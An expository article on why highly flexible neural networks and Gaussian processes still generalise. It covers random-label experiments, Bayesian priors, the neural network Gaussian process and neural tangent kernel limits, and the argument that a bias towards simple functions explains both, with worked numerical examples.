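# Why neural networks and Gaussian processes both generalise, and whether the reason is Bayesian

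## Flexible models that fit anything and still predict well

Neural networks and Gaussian processes are methods of supervised learning, in which a program learns from example inputs paired with their correct outputs and then predicts the outputs for new inputs. A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units, whose connections have adjustable weights, or parameters. Training changes these weights in small steps until the outputs match the examples. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and it predicts by weighting the known examples according to how closely they resemble the new input. Both methods can fit almost any set of examples exactly, including meaningless ones, yet both often predict well on new inputs. A very wide neural network is also mathematically close to a Gaussian process, which has led several researchers to suspect that both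 methods predict well for the same reason, and to look for that reason in Bayesian statistics.

### Why good prediction needs explaining

In this literature, a function is an input-output relation, so two networks with different parameters compute the same function if they give the same output for every input. A function's training error is the share of training examples it gets wrong. Its test error is the share it gets wrong among examples held out of training. Test error estimates how often the function will err on new cases from the same source, so a method generalises well when it finds functions with low test error.

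CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. On these pictures alone, a function is a list of 60,000 labels, and there are 10^60,000 such lists. Requiring zero training error fixes 50,000 of the labels and leaves 10,000 free, so 10^10,000 functions fit the training set perfectly. Picking one of these uniformly at random is the same as guessing each test label at random, which gets about 1,000 right, give or take 30 or so. Almost all of the 10^10,000 functions therefore score between 9 and 11 per cent on the test set, and fewer than one in 10^2,200 gets even half of it right.

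So a random choice among the functions that fit would do no better than guessing. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one function over another when both fit the training data equally well, and every method that generalises must have one. The nearest-neighbour rule, for example, gives a new picture the label of the most similar training picture, which picks out one function from the enormous number that fit. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, recall a classical theorem that, with enough data, this rule's expected error on new cases is at most twice the lowest any method could achieve, even though its training error is always zero. They also distinguish inductive bias from regularisation, by which they mean giving up some accuracy on the training data in return for a simpler function.

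An inductive bias can work by restriction, which rules some functions out, or by preference, which ranks functions but leaves them all available. The traditional theory of generalisation relies mostly on restriction and centres on the capacity of a class of functions. The best-known measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, three points in a plane that are not in a row can be divided by a straight line in all eight ways, but no four points can be divided in all sixteen, so straight lines in the plane have VC dimension three.

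If a class of functions has capacity c and there are n training examples, then with high probability the training error and the true error of every function in the class differ by at most roughly √(c/n), so the two are close when c is much smaller than n. This is because a class that can produce only a few patterns of labels is unlikely to match the training labels by luck. When c is as large as n, the bound is about 1, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway. Such reasoning led to the textbook picture of a U-shaped curve, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes as the classical paradigm. As a model becomes more complex, its test error first falls because the model can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises because it begins to capture noise.

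Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that this theory gives the conditions under which good generalisation is guaranteed for every possible source of data. No theorem shows that a method without this guarantee will fail; that was a statistician's intuition. Capacity is also not the same as the number of parameters, since the family of curves sin(αx) has one parameter but infinite VC dimension. For neural networks, though, capacity does grow with the number of weights, and networks commonly have far more weights than training examples, so the classical intuition is that they should overfit badly.

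### Networks that learn random labels

One natural reply is that networks are restricted after all, but less visibly. The architecture may be able to express a very large class of functions, while training reaches only a small, well-behaved part of it. If so, the relevant capacity is that of the smaller class, and the classical account still holds.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran an experiment that bears directly on this reply. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, then trained standard networks with the same optimiser and settings they had used for the true labels. This left no relationship between the pictures and the labels to learn. The table gives their results for four networks without regularisation. On the true labels, all four reached 100 per cent training accuracy.

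| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

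The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on random labels and 0.11 per cent test accuracy. The networks could also fit pictures made of random pixels. When the experimenters corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. The networks evidently learned the real pattern left in the data while memorising the corrupted labels.

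If training could reach only a low-capacity class of functions, as the restricted-class reply holds, training error and test error would be close whatever the labels. Random labels force the test error to about 90 per cent, so the training error should also have been near 90 per cent, but it was near zero. Ordinary training can therefore reach functions that match 50,000 arbitrary labels, and no capacity bound on the class of functions it can reach can explain why the same procedure does well on the true labels.

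Explicit regularisation does little to support the reply either. With random cropping of the pictures and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the small Inception network reached 89.05 per cent on the test set, against 85.75 per cent without them. On ImageNet the difference was larger, 77.84 against 59.80 per cent top-1 accuracy, but even the lower figure is far above the 0.1 per cent expected from random guessing. An exception to the general pattern was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to fit the random labels, so some restriction may have applied to that combination. But that restriction can hardly explain why AlexNet generalised, since weight decay improved its test accuracy on the true labels by little more than one percentage point.

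Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with a single hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorise any outputs assigned to n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, and gives each hidden unit a threshold just below one of the projected points. From left to right, each point activates one more unit than the last, and that unit's outgoing weight can be set to correct the output there without changing the outputs at earlier points. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 colour values each, about 103,000 weights are enough. The networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

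### Prior, likelihood and posterior

If restriction cannot explain why these models generalise, the obvious candidate is a preference for some functions over others, which Bayesian statistics can express exactly. The prior assigns each function a probability before any data arrive. The likelihood of a function is the probability of the observed labels if that function were the true one. Multiplying each function's prior probability by its likelihood, then dividing by the sum of these products, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each function given the data. That sum is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed labels under the prior.

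Suppose, for example, that there are three inputs in a row, each labelled 0 or 1, which makes eight possible functions. Under the prior, the first label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each later label matches its left neighbour with probability 0.8. The function 000 then has prior probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, while 010, which changes twice, has 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02. Now suppose we observe, without noise, that the first and third labels are both 0.

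| Function | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 010 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 001, 011, 100, 110 | 0.08 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The marginal likelihood is 0.34, and the prediction for the middle input is 0 with probability 0.94. With a flat prior of 1/8 for every function, the posterior would have been split evenly between 000 and 010, and we would have learned nothing about the middle input from the data. This is a small example of the counting argument. The uneven prior still excludes no function, so if the labels turn out to be 0, 1, 0, the posterior moves entirely to 010. A model can therefore fit every possible set of labels and still make confident predictions from some of them. How good those predictions are depends on whether labels in the world tend to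 agree with their neighbours. More generally, Lavie and colleagues describe an inductive bias, from a Bayesian perspective, as a choice of prior over functions.

### Gaussian processes

With real-valued inputs there are infinitely many functions and no table can list them. A Gaussian process is a convenient way of specifying a prior in this situation. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, define it as a collection of random variables of which any finite number have a joint Gaussian distribution. The random variables here are the values f(x) of an unknown function at the different inputs x. One usually sets their mean to zero, and then a single ingredient fixes the whole prior: the kernel k(x, x'), which gives the covariance of f(x) and f(x'), that is, how strongly the outputs at the two inputs are expected to vary together. A common choice is the radial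 basis function (RBF) kernel, also known as the Gaussian or squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x') = exp(−|x − x'|² / 2)

It equals 1 when the inputs are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Functions drawn from this prior are smooth, and nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs.

To predict, one conditions the prior on the training data. The chapter *Regression* in the same book offers a helpful picture of this for data without noise: draw functions at random from the prior and throw away every one that misses a training point. The functions that remain are samples from the posterior. Doing this literally would take forever, but for Gaussian distributions the answer has a closed form. Let y be the list of n training outputs, K the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs, c the list of kernel values between a new input z and each training input, σ² the variance of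 the noise in the outputs, and I the identity matrix. Then the posterior for f(z) is Gaussian, with

mean = cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(z, z) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c

The mean is a weighted sum of the training outputs. The variance starts at its prior value and shrinks according to how informative the training inputs are about z. The outputs y do not appear in the variance.

Suppose there is one noiseless training point, with output 1 at x = 0, and we want to predict the output at z = 0.5. The kernel value between the two inputs is exp(−0.125) = 0.88 and K is the number 1, so the predicted mean is 0.88 and the variance is 1 − 0.88² = 0.22. Now add a second training point, with output −1 at x = 2. Its kernel value is exp(−1.125) = 0.32 with z and exp(−2) = 0.14 with the first training point. Inverting the 2 × 2 matrix K and multiplying by c gives weights of 0.854 for the first output and 0.209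 for the second. The second point therefore lowers the mean to 0.854 × 1 + 0.209 × (−1) = 0.645 and the variance to 0.18. For classification, one can code two classes as +1 and −1 and take the sign of the mean, which here assigns z to the class of its nearer neighbour.

### The same puzzle again

A Gaussian process with no noise term will pass through any set of training labels, provided K has an inverse. When we use the formula to predict at a training input, c is identical to a column of K. Multiplying c by the inverse of K therefore gives a vector with a 1 in that training point's position and 0 everywhere else, so the mean is exactly the output we supplied.

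For the RBF kernel it always does if the inputs are distinct, and Micchelli (1986), in *Interpolation of Scattered Data*, gives a short proof. The kernel k(x, x') equals the average of cos(ω·(x − x')) over frequencies ω drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. Take any numbers u₁, …, uₙ that are not all zero. The double sum of uᵢ uⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) then equals the average over ω of

(Σ uⱼ cos ω·xⱼ)² + (Σ uⱼ sin ω·xⱼ)²

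This is never negative. It could be zero only if the weighted waves cancelled at every frequency, and waves belonging to distinct points cannot do that, so the double sum is always positive. If K had no inverse, some choice of the u's would make the sum zero, so K has an inverse.

Thresholding such a Gaussian process can therefore produce every possible labelling of any finite set of distinct points. The resulting classifier has infinite VC dimension, so the classical bound on its error is vacuous, as it is for a large network. Yet it can still predict unseen examples. Zhang and colleagues fitted CIFAR-10 exactly with a Gaussian kernel on the raw pixels, without regularisation, and classified 54 per cent of the test images correctly, slightly more than with their fully connected networks. When they first passed the images through a convolutional network with random, untrained filters, accuracy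 rose to 83 per cent.

Belkin and colleagues also found that kernel machines fitted exactly or almost exactly gave test results that were the best or close to it on six real datasets. When fitted exactly, these machines make the same predictions as the mean of a noise-free Gaussian process. They could fit random labels too. With a Laplacian kernel, which is less smooth than the related RBF kernel, reaching zero training error on MNIST (a set of handwritten digits) took 4 passes through the data for the true labels and 7 for random ones. With the RBF kernel, it took 20 passes for the true labels and 873 for random ones. The two kernels still did about equally well on test data, so Belkin and colleagues conclude that generalisation has to do with the structure of the kernel and little to do with how easily an optimiser can fit noise.

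The capacity account for kernels is hard to save by counting only functions of small norm. The norm measures how large and how wiggly a function is. Belkin and colleagues proved that, when the labels contain some noise, any function that fits them with a margin under a smooth kernel must have a norm that grows nearly exponentially with the amount of data, so most norm-based bounds get worse as data accumulate. In one of their synthetic tests, 1 per cent label noise raised the norm more than tenfold while the test error stayed at the lowest achievable level.

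### Three questions

Large networks and Gaussian processes can both fit anything, so the usual guarantee applies to neither, yet both generalise on real data. This raises three questions that are easy to confuse: why such flexible models generalise, whether the reason is the same for both, and, if so, whether it is Bayesian.

Answering the first question does not settle the second. Both methods might prefer simple functions, for instance, but the preference could come from the kernel in Gaussian processes and from gradient descent in neural networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues would add that the appeal to simplicity is incomplete, since they know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function to good prediction in the way that capacity theory does for classes of functions. The third question is also separate. Gaussian process regression is Bayesian by construction. Neural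 network training, at least on its face, is not, because it ends at a single setting of the parameters and nobody multiplies a prior by a likelihood. A method can also fit every label and predict well without being Bayesian in any obvious sense, as the nearest-neighbour rule does.

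## How a very wide neural network becomes a Gaussian process

Before training, a programmer sets a neural network's weights at random. Each draw of weights gives a function, so an architecture and a distribution over its weights together define a prior over functions. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, call the rule that takes each parameter setting to its function the parameter-function map. Many settings can give the same function, so the prior probability of a function f, written P(f), is the total probability of all the settings that give f. For a network of ordinary size, P(f) has no convenient formula, but as the layers get wider, the prior approaches a Gaussian process whose kernel we can compute.

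### One hidden layer

Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, studied this limit for networks with a single hidden layer. Such a network with N hidden units computes

f(x) = b + v₁h₁(x) + … + v_N h_N(x), where hⱼ(x) = φ(aⱼ + uⱼ·x)

Here uⱼ and aⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of hidden unit j, vⱼ is its outgoing weight, b is the output bias, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice of φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. We draw all the parameters independently from Gaussian distributions with mean zero. The output bias has variance σ_b², and each outgoing weight has variance σ_w²/N.

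For a fixed input x, the N terms vⱼhⱼ(x) are independent random numbers with the same distribution, because each hidden unit has its own weights. By the central limit theorem, if the terms have finite variance, their sum is close to Gaussian when N is large and becomes exactly Gaussian as N goes to infinity. Dividing the weight variance by N keeps the typical size of the output from growing like √N.

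A Gaussian process requires more than this, since the outputs at any finite set of inputs must be jointly Gaussian. The same argument covers that case. Each hidden unit now contributes a list of numbers, one for each input, and these lists are independent from unit to unit, so the version of the theorem for vectors applies. To find the kernel, multiply f(x) by f(x') and take the average over random weights. Products that involve the outgoing weights of two different units average to zero, which leaves

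k(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(x) h(x')]

where h is a single random hidden unit and E denotes the average over its weights. Two inputs therefore have strongly correlated outputs when a random hidden unit tends to respond strongly to both.

The Gaussian limit requires finite variance. Neal also considered weights from heavy-tailed distributions, for which a few very large weights can dominate the sum however many units there are, and the resulting priors behave quite differently. Williams's *Computing with Infinite Networks* points out that Neal's argument proves a limiting Gaussian process exists but doesn't give its covariance function, and derives that function for certain choices of φ and weight distribution.

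### More hidden layers

*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) extended the result to deep networks by repeating the argument at each layer. A unit in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum over the first, as the output did above, so in the limit its input is a draw from a Gaussian process. Two units in the second layer share first-layer units but weight them independently, so the covariance between their inputs is zero. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence. The next layer therefore also sums independent terms, and the central limit theorem applies again.

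This gives a recursion for the kernel. If inputs have d coordinates, and each weight has variance σ_w² divided by the number of units that feed into its layer, then

K⁰(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² (x·x')/d

Kˡ(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[φ(z) φ(z')]

where z and z' are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and take their variances and covariance from Kˡ⁻¹. Only three numbers pass from one layer to the next: the two variances and the covariance. We can thus find the prior of an infinitely wide network of any depth without ever drawing a weight. The resulting process is the neural network Gaussian process, or NNGP.

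The derivation has a gap at finite width, because units in the second layer become independent only once the first layer is infinite. Lee, Bahri and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the widths to infinity one layer at a time, starting nearest the input. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved convergence when all the layers grow together, which is closer to how people widen real networks. Their proof replaces independence with the weaker fact that swapping units in a layer doesn't change their joint distribution. It covers any fixed number of layers and any continuous φ whose size grows at most linearly, including ReLU and most other common choices but not the exponential.

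For ReLU units the average in the recursion has a closed form:

Kˡ(x, x') = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(Kˡ⁻¹(x, x) Kˡ⁻¹(x', x')) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

where θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the two inputs under Kˡ⁻¹.

### Two inputs at 60 degrees

Take σ_w² = 2, no biases, and two inputs of equal length at an angle of 60 degrees, scaled so that K⁰ gives each of them variance 1. When we pair an input with itself, θ is 0 and the formula returns the previous variance, so the variance remains 1 at every layer. A ReLU removes half of the mean square of its input on average, and a weight variance of 2 exactly makes up for this. The correlation ρ between the two inputs then changes at each hidden layer by the rule

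new ρ = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / π, where cos θ = old ρ

Bernstein and Yue (2021) derive the same rule in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*. If θ starts at 60° (1.047 radians), the initial correlation is cos θ = 0.5. The first hidden layer gives a correlation of (0.866 + 2.094 × 0.5)/π = 0.609, so θ is now 52.5° (0.916 radians). The second gives (0.793 + 2.226 × 0.609)/π = 0.684.

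Suppose we observe, without noise, that the output at the first input is 1. With a prior variance of 1 at both inputs, the Gaussian process then predicts a mean of ρ at the second input, with variance 1 − ρ². The table also gives the probability that an untrained random network's outputs at the two inputs have the same sign, which is 1 − θ/π, where θ = arccos ρ.

| Hidden layers | Correlation, and predicted mean | Remaining variance | Chance of the same sign |
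|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 71% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 85% |

A deeper random ReLU network is thus more likely to give similar outputs for two rather different inputs. Its prior gives more probability to functions that change little across the input space and less to functions that separate the two inputs sharply. The prior does not rule out sharp separation, because the correlation between the two outputs stays below 1.

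Extra layers mostly remove the contrast between distant inputs and leave small local differences nearly unchanged, so depth does not simply make functions smoother. For two inputs only 6 degrees apart, one hidden layer raises the correlation from 0.9945 to 0.9946. This reduces the shortfall from 1 by about 2 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the inputs 60 degrees apart.

At extreme depth every correlation approaches 1 and the prior favours functions that are almost constant. Lee, Bahri and colleagues found that the accuracy of the corresponding Gaussian process then falls to chance, because the remaining differences between inputs become too small for the computer's numerical precision. Not all architectures favour slowly varying functions. If φ is the S-shaped tanh function and the weight variance is large compared with the bias variance, similar inputs become less alike at each layer.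 Lee, Bahri and colleagues obtained the best accuracy with variances near the boundary between inputs becoming more alike and becoming less alike. So the central limit theorem explains why the prior is Gaussian, but the functions the prior favours depend on φ, the depth and the variances.

### Networks of finite width

Matthews and colleagues checked how quickly networks approach the limit as they widen. They passed ten random inputs through 2,000 random ReLU networks and compared the outputs with 2,000 draws from the matching Gaussian process. At every depth, the two sets of outputs became more alike as the networks widened, but deeper networks had to be wider to get equally close.

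Matthews and colleagues also compared the predictions of finite networks and the Gaussian process after conditioning on data. They used networks with three hidden layers of only 50 units each, and sampled the weights from the exact Bayesian posterior by a slow but reliable method. On one dataset of 100 points, the sampling took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the Gaussian process calculation took seconds. The predictions agreed closely on five of six datasets. On the sixth, which concerned the water resistance of yacht hulls, the finite network predicted noticeably better. That dataset had the most input variables, but still only six, and no dataset had more than 100 training points. Matthews and colleagues warn against extrapolating to larger problems.

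### Why the weights of a wide network barely move

So far we have considered random networks, with or without conditioning on data. Ordinary training instead starts from one random network and adjusts its weights by gradient descent. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) showed that this process also has a simple infinite-width limit, but with a different kernel.

Suppose we train on inputs x₁, …, xₙ with target outputs y₁, …, yₙ, and measure the error by half the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². Gradient descent moves each parameter θₚ in proportion to its effect on this error. That movement in turn changes the output at every other input x, in proportion to the derivative of f(x) with respect to θₚ. Adding up these changes over all the parameters gives, for very small steps with learning rate η,

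df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

Θ(x, x') = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x')/∂θₚ

Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It measures how much a correction to the output at x' also shifts the output at x. These equations hold at any width, but they are generally hard to solve because Θ changes with the parameters.

In a very wide network Θ hardly changes, because each weight moves very little. With one hidden layer, we can write the output as (1/√N) Σ vⱼhⱼ(x), with each vⱼ of typical size 1. This is the same random function as before, with the scaling moved out of the weights. If N is 10,000, the derivative of the output with respect to each vⱼ is about 0.01. Gradient descent can then raise the output by 1 by moving each vⱼ about 0.01 in the helpful direction, since each weight contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and there are 10,000 of them. In general each weight moves by about 1/√N, which vanishes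 as N grows, while the combined effect on the output stays the same size.

The incoming weights of the hidden units follow the same pattern, since their derivatives also carry a factor of 1/√N. Because the weights move so little, each hidden unit responds to each input almost as it did at the start, so the derivatives, and hence the kernel Θ, stay almost fixed. In Jacot and colleagues' experiments with networks of depth four, the kernel had grown visibly after 200 training steps at width 500 but was nearly unchanged at width 10,000.

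Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that if the derivatives are constant, the output is the initial output plus a linear function of the changes in the parameters, although it remains a nonlinear function of the input. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. With increasing width, the relative change in the weights fell as one over the square root of the width in the first and last layers, and as one over the width in the layers between them.

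### What a wide trained network predicts

With Θ fixed, the training equation has an exact solution. Let X stand for the list of training inputs, y for their target outputs and f₀ for the function the network computed before training. If training runs until the network fits the data exactly, the final function is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The network thus keeps its random initial function and adds a correction, which Θ spreads from the training inputs to all other inputs. If we average over many random starts, f₀ averages to zero and the mean prediction is

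Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y

This is the noise-free Gaussian process mean from the previous section, with Θ as the kernel. Jacot and colleagues note that it is also the most probable function given the data, under a Gaussian process prior with kernel Θ. Only the mean matches, since the spread of trained networks around it generally differs from that of a Bayesian posterior.

A second recursion, which runs alongside the one for K, gives the limiting NTK. It starts from Θ⁰ = K⁰ and continues with

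Θˡ(x, x') = Θˡ⁻¹(x, x') · σ_w² E[φ'(z) φ'(z')] + Kˡ(x, x')

where φ' is the slope of φ, and z and z' are as before. The final term comes from learning in the last layer and the product from learning in all the layers below. For ReLU the slope is 1 when a unit is active and 0 when it is not. With σ_w² = 2, the factor σ_w² E[φ'(z) φ'(z')] then comes to 1 − θ/π.

For the two inputs at 60 degrees and one hidden layer, this factor is 2/3, so Θ(x, x') = 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.609 = 0.942. Pairing an input with itself gives 1 × 1 + 1 = 2. If we train the network to output 1 at the first input, the mean prediction at the second is 0.942/2 = 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the NNGP. With two hidden layers, the figures are 0.45 and 0.68. The observation thus affects the prediction at the distant input less under gradient descent on all the layers than under Bayesian conditioning. This is because the incoming weights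 of a ReLU unit can transfer learning between two inputs only if both activate the unit, which becomes less likely as the angle between them grows. The inductive bias of an architecture can therefore differ somewhat depending on whether we condition it on data or train it.

The NTK also determines the order in which a wide network learns. The error on the training set splits into fixed patterns, the eigenvectors of Θ(X, X), and the error along each pattern shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. For 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first pattern was almost constant across the digits, so a wide network would correct the overall level of its output about 40 times faster than it would learn the next pattern. Patterns with small eigenvalues are typically noisier, and stopping training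 early leaves them mostly unlearned. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) cites earlier work showing that the smallest eigenvalue sets how long the network takes to fit the whole training set.

### Which kernel applies

If we freeze the hidden layers at their random initial weights and train only the output layer, the product in the NTK recursion disappears and Θ becomes K. Lee, Xiao and colleagues show that gradient descent then gives exactly the NNGP posterior in the limit, matching both its mean and its spread. The last column of the table gives the mean output at the example's second input, for networks with one hidden layer that output 1 at the first input.

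| Infinitely wide network | What it describes | Layers that change | Kernel | Mean in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | The prior over functions | None | NNGP | 0 |
| Random network conditioned on data | The Bayesian posterior | Effectively only the last, as the hidden layers keep their prior behaviour | NNGP | 0.61 |
| Last layer trained by gradient descent | Functions reached from random starts | Last only | NNGP | 0.61 |
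| All layers trained by gradient descent | Functions reached from random starts | All, each weight by a vanishing amount | NTK for the correction, NNGP for the random start | 0.47 |

The two kernels can give similar predictions in practice. Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units on 128 examples, and measured the mean and spread of their outputs at new inputs. Both closely matched the NTK formulas throughout training. The NNGP posterior was similar to the distribution of the trained networks' outputs, but there were noticeable differences.

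### What the limits assume, and where real networks depart from them

Both limits keep the training set fixed while the width goes to infinity, so a wide network may still be far from either limit if it has many training examples. Lee, Xiao and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linear approximation shrinks as the network widens and grows with the size of the dataset. In *Lecture notes*, Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) describe both limits as "lazy learning", in which the distribution of the weights after training stays close to the initial distribution. If width and dataset size instead grow in proportion, the hidden layers adapt to the task.

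Practical networks often have far fewer units in any layer than training examples, so the theorems don't guarantee that the limits describe them. The approximation can still be better than this suggests. Lee, Xiao and colleagues trained a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, and its linear version closely matched its outputs and accuracy.

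The theorems also hold the number of layers fixed, and experiments by Matthews and colleagues suggest that a width that is large enough for a shallow network may be too small for a deep one. The result for the prior requires independent weights with variances inversely proportional to the width. Common initialisation methods meet these conditions, but the weights of a trained network may not.

The NTK limit needs further conditions on training. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant over a bounded training time if φ has a bounded second derivative. Their proof does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero, but they expected the result to hold without this condition. Lee, Xiao and colleagues extended the guarantee to training of any length with the squared error, provided that the smallest eigenvalue of Θ(X, X) is positive and the learning rate is below 2 divided by the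 sum of its smallest and largest eigenvalues. If we train on both inputs of the example with one hidden layer, the eigenvalues are 2 + 0.942 and 2 − 0.942, so the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. At higher learning rates, the theorem does not guarantee that the weights stay near their starting point.

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the correct label, so some outputs keep growing as long as training continues. Lee, Xiao and colleagues found that the linear approximation can become much worse late in such training. If the factor of 1/√N is replaced with 1/N, the weights must move much further to change the output, and a wide network can then have a limit in which its hidden layers learn features.

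## The view that one bias towards simple functions explains both

A Gaussian process predicts well without gradient descent, using a fixed kernel. If neural networks predict well for the same reason, that reason must already be present in a random network, before any training. The physicist Ard Louis and colleagues at Oxford have argued in a series of papers that random networks compute simple functions far more often than complex ones, that the matching Gaussian processes have the same bias, and that this bias explains most of why both generalise.

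### The argument for a common explanation

Joar Skalse, a computer scientist who co-wrote some of these papers, has given a short argument for expecting a single explanation:

1. By default, a method that can fit almost any labels should predict new labels no better than chance, because almost all the functions that fit are bad.
2. Networks and Gaussian processes can both fit almost any labels, and both predict much better than chance.
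3. The two methods correspond closely, since a very wide random network is nearly a Gaussian process.
4. It would be odd for two closely related methods to escape the default for unrelated reasons.
5. So whatever makes Gaussian processes generalise is probably most of what makes networks generalise.

The conclusion is only probable. Skalse accepts that gradient descent adds some inductive bias, but thinks its contribution is small.

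Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, make a similar case by separating two questions. Their first-order question is why a model that can fit anything generalises at all, and their second-order question is how to improve a model that already generalises. They note in the *Supplementary Information* that the kernel limits of networks, the NNGP and the NTK, also generalise, even though these could have fitted the training data by memorising it. They conclude that the answer to the first-order question is unlikely to depend on the differences between a full network and its kernel limit.

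The sizes of the effects give this some support. According to the same supplement, training with small batches of examples instead of large ones can improve accuracy by up to 5 per cent. By comparison, the unregularised networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored between 40 and 76 percentage points above chance. Gaussian processes can't learn features. Mingard, Rees and colleagues accept that this matters in practice, especially on large datasets, but they claim that most of the improvement over chance doesn't require feature learning.

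### Why some functions fill more of parameter space

The Oxford group's candidate for the common cause is the parameter-function map, which gives some functions a much larger share of the parameter space than others. We can work out these shares exactly for a very small network, a perceptron with two inputs p and q, each 0 or 1. It has two weights u and v and a bias c, and it outputs 1 if up + vq + c is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose we draw u, v and c uniformly between −1 and 1, so the parameter space is a cube of volume 8.

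To compute AND, the perceptron must output 1 only when both inputs are 1. This requires c, u + c and v + c to be negative and u + v + c to be positive. If we write t for −c, u and v must both be below t while their sum is above t. For a given t between 0 and 1, the pairs (u, v) that satisfy this form a triangle of area t²/2. Integrating this area over t gives a volume of 1/6, which is 1/48 of the cube. The same method gives the shares of all sixteen functions.

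| Function | Outputs for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Share of the cube |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 0000; 1111 | 13/48 each |
| AND; NAND | 0001; 1110 | 1/48 each |
| XOR; XNOR | 0110; 1001 | 0 |
| The ten others, such as OR (0111) and "copy p" (0011) | | 2/48 each |

The two constant functions together take up more than half of the cube. If all sixteen functions were equally likely, each would take up 3/48 of it. XOR, which outputs 1 when the inputs differ, is impossible. It would need c and u + v + c to both be negative while u + c and v + c are both positive, but the two pairs always have the same sum.

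These shares are a prior over functions, which we can condition on data. Suppose we observe that the output is 0 for the inputs 00, 01 and 10. Only "always 0" and AND fit, with shares of 13/48 and 1/48, so the output for 11 is 0 with probability 13/14, or 93 per cent. A flat prior would give 50 per cent. The example also shows that volume is only a rough guide to simplicity. "Copy p" ignores one of its inputs yet has no more volume than OR. AND has half as much volume as OR, although the two seem equally simple.

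The bias persists in perceptrons with more inputs. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied a perceptron with n inputs, no bias term and weights distributed symmetrically about zero. They proved that the number of input patterns for which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and then chooses their signs. Each of the 2ⁿ equally likely choices of signs gives a different count. With two weights of sizes 2 and 1, for example, the signs ++, +−, −+ and −− give 3, 2, 1 and 0 input patterns with a positive sum.

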